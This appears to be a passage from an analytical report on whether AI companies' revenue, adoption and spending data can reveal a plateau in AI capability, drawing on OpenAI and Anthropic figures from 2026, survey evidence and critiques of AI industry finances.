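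The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, added revenue to its model in August 2026. The group wants to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates that date in three ways, from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from revenue. For the third, it found that revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

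revenue = *R*₀ × 10<sup>(ECI − *E*₀)/15</sup>

*R*₀ is the leading developer's annualised revenue when the index stands at *E*₀. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, revenue would grow 8.6-fold a year. Someone who used the formula to infer the index from revenue would take a year of flat revenue to mean a year without progress.

The forecasters don't recommend that. They warn that the formula ignores profit margins and the share of computing power that goes to customers, and that the true relationship may not be exponential. They give more weight to programmers' speed than to revenue, and they expect revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year. Their three methods gave similar dates, which they find somewhat encouraging. But they admit they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their views.

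The tenfold figure also fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to a little over $20 billion in 2025. If the index rose at its usual rate, that is about 3.6-fold per 15 points. The two companies were selling models of broadly similar ability, so most of the difference in growth must come from something else, such as Anthropic's much smaller starting point and its success with programmers.

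### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Annualised revenue is the current pace of sales extended over 12 months. OpenAI calculates this by adding its active subscriptions to a projection of recent usage, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Each company chooses its own method, so the figure is less reliable than audited revenue.

| Company and period | Revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
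| OpenAI, 2024 | $6 billion annualised | company statement |
| OpenAI, 2025 | over $20 billion annualised | company statement |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion in the quarter | unnamed source |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | about $50 billion annualised | company, to investors |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | about $50 billion annualised | unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion in the year | share-sale filing |
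| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion in the year | share-sale filing |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion in the quarter | share-sale filing |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion in the quarter | amended filing |
| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $81 billion annualised | company filings |

OpenAI's first two figures come from its finance chief, according to Sherwood News. The quarterly figure comes from one person familiar with the matter, whom Bloomberg quoted in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

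Anthropic's filing is better evidence. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) gives its annual accounts, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes the 2 November amendment that contains the third-quarter figures. US rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in such a filing but not the part-year figures, so the 2026 numbers may have had less scrutiny. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026) reports the annualised $81 billion.

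The two companies' totals aren't directly comparable. Anthropic counts all customer spending on its models through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). One company's figures can also be inconsistent over time. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, writes that OpenAI's annualised figure dropped from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. If so, at least part of this 29% fall doesn't reflect a loss of revenue.

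### Tripling revenue with frozen capability

Revenue is the product of three quantities:

revenue = customers × use per customer × price per unit of use

Revenue can grow without any gain in capability. Suppose every AI company stopped improving its models. Over the next year, the number of customer firms doubles, and each firm spends 1.5 times as much because its staff have found more uses for the same model. Revenue then triples. By the AI Futures formula, that would indicate a gain of 7 ECI points, or about six months of progress, even though the models had not improved.

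| Invented case | Customers | Use per customer | Price | Revenue | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption spreads | 2 times | 1.5 times | unchanged | 3 times | frozen |
| Price war | 1.25 times | 2 times | 0.4 times | unchanged | rising |
| Chip shortage | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | rising |
| Saturated market | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | frozen |

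Strong revenue growth is therefore likely both in the early years of a plateau and during a lull, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Flat revenue across the whole industry for a year or two would be more informative, but an observer would still have to rule out a price war or a shortage as the cause.

A company that catches up with its rivals can grow very fast without any advance in the best AI available. Something close to this happened in 2024. Anthropic's revenue that year was 9.4 times its 2023 revenue, although the best ECI score from any company had barely risen in the fourteen months to May 2024. Anthropic's models were improving quickly at the time, and customers could switch to them from GPT-4.

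Revenue can be inflated too. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post trusts revenue least of the three measures, because many firms are only running trials and some of the money is circular. Mint notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, customers, distributors and competitors. An investor could in effect pay for some of the sales that make its investment look successful. Such arrangements could support revenue for a while, but they are unlikely to explain Anthropic's 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier.

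### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes as a rebound after slower growth. But The Wall Street Journal's sources said annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's internal forecast. The sources blamed a weak launch of GPT-6.2, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. Neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI hoped.

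Under the AI Futures formula, revenue should have grown 43% in two months at the usual pace. The sources' explanation covers only part of the period, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.2 Astra until 17 November and the release can't have caused the flat weeks before that. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a plausible cause of those weeks, since it left OpenAI without the new flagship it had planned for October.

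Lower prices may have contributed too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two others in its range. OpenAI would earn less from the same amount of work if customers moved it to Terra. Businesses can also leave for open models. Pinterest told investors that open models trained on its own data had cut the cost of some operations by more than 92%, according to ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026). These cheaper options hold down revenue even as the best models improve.

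The stall will hardly show in OpenAI's quarterly revenue. If the annualised rate stays at $50 billion until the end of December, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. This is because sales grew throughout the summer, so the average rate in the third quarter was lower than the rate OpenAI had reached by the end of September.

Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, customers' dislike of several Opus models, the way Fable handles their data, and perhaps the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The $10 billion added in October was a 14% increase. Three months at that rate would give about 48% growth, nearly the same as in the third quarter.

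During that slower third quarter, METR was working inside Anthropic and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Part of the contrast arises because customers can't buy unreleased models, but it is still a clear recent case of revenue growth slowing while capability growth sped up.

### How long firms take to use what they have

Adoption moves more slowly than revenue. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of US businesses using AI, as measured by a Census Bureau survey question, had risen from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that rate of 6 percentage points a year, it would take nearly five more years for half of US firms to use AI, and the share could keep rising throughout that time even if models didn't improve. More than three years after GPT-4 came out, 78% of firms still weren't using AI by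 this measure, so the share using it at any moment reflects models that are several years old as well as the latest ones.

Other surveys give much higher numbers because they count different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at nearly 53% of the population within three years. The National, citing the same index, reports that 88% of organisations surveyed used AI in at least one part of their business, though few used agents in any given part. It also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis estimate that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. Hours are a better measure of how much room for growth remains, because a firm counts as an adopter whether it tries a chatbot once or uses one for half its work.

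Profits lag further behind. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Yet among firms with over $1 billion in revenue, the share extending AI agents across their business rose from 27% to 40%. If those projects pay off, the effect on profits comes at least a year after the decision to expand. The survey question can also hide progress, because a firm whose gain from AI grew from 1% of profit to 5% would give the same answer both times.

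In software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. The extra code may need a few months to pass through review and testing, in which case releases should catch up. If they don't, other work, such as deciding what to build, or demand for new software is probably limiting them. Better coding models would then do little to increase releases, so a flat number of releases would not show that the models had stopped improving.

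The effect on programmers' speed is also hard to measure. The National cites a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on familiar projects when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The AI Futures Project cites another METR study that found they worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought this was an underestimate, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. Anyone looking for a plateau in productivity data would have to account for such biases first.

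### Zitron's three trillion dollars

In *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026), Zitron, a technology writer and podcaster, argues that AI is a bubble built on hype and deceit, and that it needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He starts with the cost of 190 gigawatts of planned data centres, which he puts at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, based on an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that each gigawatt costs $80 billion to $100 billion. At that price, the total would be $15 trillion to $19 trillion, which would make the problem Zitron describes worse.

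Zitron estimates that lenders provide barely $250 billion a year for data centres and would have to provide two to four times as much. Google had sold $85 billion of shares and Meta was considering a sale, which he takes as a sign that even the richest companies were finding it harder to borrow. Anthropic had promised to spend about $375 billion on computing power, and Zitron says it must reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay that bill.

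Anthropic has since done much better than this argument implied. Its annualised revenue of $81 billion is already nearly half of the 2029 target. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then a loss of $567 million in the third. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion from the public, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports, and another $26 billion privately. But its commitments have also grown, to about $895 billion according to The Tech Portal, so it probably needs far more revenue than Zitron's $174 billion.

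OpenAI fits his account better. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026) says the 2026 figure is 80% above the original plan. OpenAI also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and ynet reports that it was struggling to raise even that, partly because Anthropic's sale had drawn on the same investors.

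OpenAI had more than $100 billion in reserves at the end of September, enough to last over two years at the rate it is expected to draw them down. That rate depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion in 2027. If revenue reached only $70 billion and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would use up $75 billion that year instead of $40 billion. Some costs would fall if customers used its products less, but the reserves would still run out much sooner.

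The $3 trillion figure itself can't be tested yet. If it means total revenue from 2027 to 2030, OpenAI and Anthropic could together earn that much if their combined annualised revenue of $131 billion grew 84% a year. Both companies grew faster than that over the past year. Their combined revenue would then reach about $1.5 trillion in 2030 alone, and few forecasters would project such growth for four years with much confidence.

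Zitron has a serious case about the AI industry's finances, especially OpenAI's, but his figures are not evidence that models have stopped getting better. Between his essay in June 2026 and the end of November, METR reported that AI could complete much longer tasks, and OpenAI published pretraining losses that showed rapid improvement.

### From a funding shortage to a lull

A financial slowdown could still slow progress in capability, because a fairly small drop in a company's total funding can become a large cut to its research and training. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, all of which it spends on serving customers, and raises another $40 billion from investors for research and training. If investors then offer only $20 billion, the company has to cut its total spending by 22%. It won't want to turn paying customers away, so the whole cut falls on research and training, which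 lose half their budget.

If investors lost confidence, AI progress would take time to slow. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within 12 months, whatever happens to its share price, and it can use the chips it pays for. Models already in training would also come out. A lull might therefore begin a year or more after the loss of confidence, when people no longer connected the two.

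Weaker models could then make the financial problem worse. Customers would have less reason to increase their spending, revenue would fall short of expectations, and investors would offer still less. From outside, this could look much like a technical ceiling, but the order of events helps to tell them apart. In a financial lull, funding and training compute fall before test scores flatten, whereas in a plateau, scores flatten while compute is still growing, and investors leave afterwards. A financial lull could also end as soon as funding returned.

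Investors were uneasy before Anthropic's share sale. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in AI and technology shares in October, higher borrowing costs, and doubts that spending on data centres would pay off quickly. Within a week, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The sale still succeeded, so OpenAI is the only company where the first step towards a lull may have happened so far.

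### Spending that depends on better models

Net revenue retention is more informative than total revenue because it excludes growth from new customers. It compares what last year's customers spend now with what they spent then. Kahawatungu gives Anthropic's figure as about 900%, which means those customers' spending had grown about ninefold. Total revenue grew about 12-fold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, which suggests that most of the growth came from existing customers.

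A firm can spend nine times as much on AI by giving the same model to nine teams instead of one, so higher spending doesn't necessarily mean better models. Spending by customers that finished introducing AI a year or two ago, adjusted for price changes, would be more useful evidence. If it rose after each new model and stayed flat in between, better models would be the most likely reason. If it then stayed flat through several releases in a row, that would be fairly good evidence that the new models offered these customers little.

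A second useful measure is how much work customers delegate that they couldn't delegate before. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) comes close to measuring this. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to OpenAI's large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per business user, while all requests grew only 1.4-fold. The researchers also compared 19 departments, such as engineering and marketing. Departments tended to shift more of their requests to the large models where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, the test of professional tasks.

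The correlation between test gains and usage growth was only 0.34, so test gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With 19 departments, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so there may be no relationship. Request counts also don't show whether the large models were doing new work or taking over tasks that cheaper ones already did well. To find out, OpenAI could record tasks that the previous model failed and check how many customers give those tasks to the new one and keep the results.

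The third measure is how much more customers will pay for the newest model than for the one before it. Suppose an attempt at a task costs $1 with the old model, and each failure wastes $5 of an employee's time. If the old model fails 30% of the time and the new one 10%, the new model saves an average of 20% of $5, or $1, per attempt, so a customer should be willing to pay up to $2 per attempt for it. If the next model also fails 10% of the time, customers have no reason to pay extra for it.

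Like a test score near 100%, this premium can't show much improvement on easy tasks. If the old model fails only 1% of the time, even a perfect successor is worth just 5 cents more, so the premium has to come from difficult work. The comparison also works only while the old model is still on sale, and a cheaper rival of similar quality can push the premium down even when the improvement is large.

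GPT-6.2 is the closest thing to a recent test, but its early sales are hard to interpret. Customers reportedly spent less on it than OpenAI had hoped, perhaps because they saw little improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Pricing could also explain the shortfall, since OpenAI had advertised the model as much cheaper than Anthropic's best for comparable work, and a cheaper model can win customers without raising revenue. The sales also cover only two weeks, which is too little time for firms to test a model and move their work to it. A better test would be the share of hard tasks that business customers give to GPT-6.2 in spring 2027, while GPT-6 Astra is still available at a lower price.
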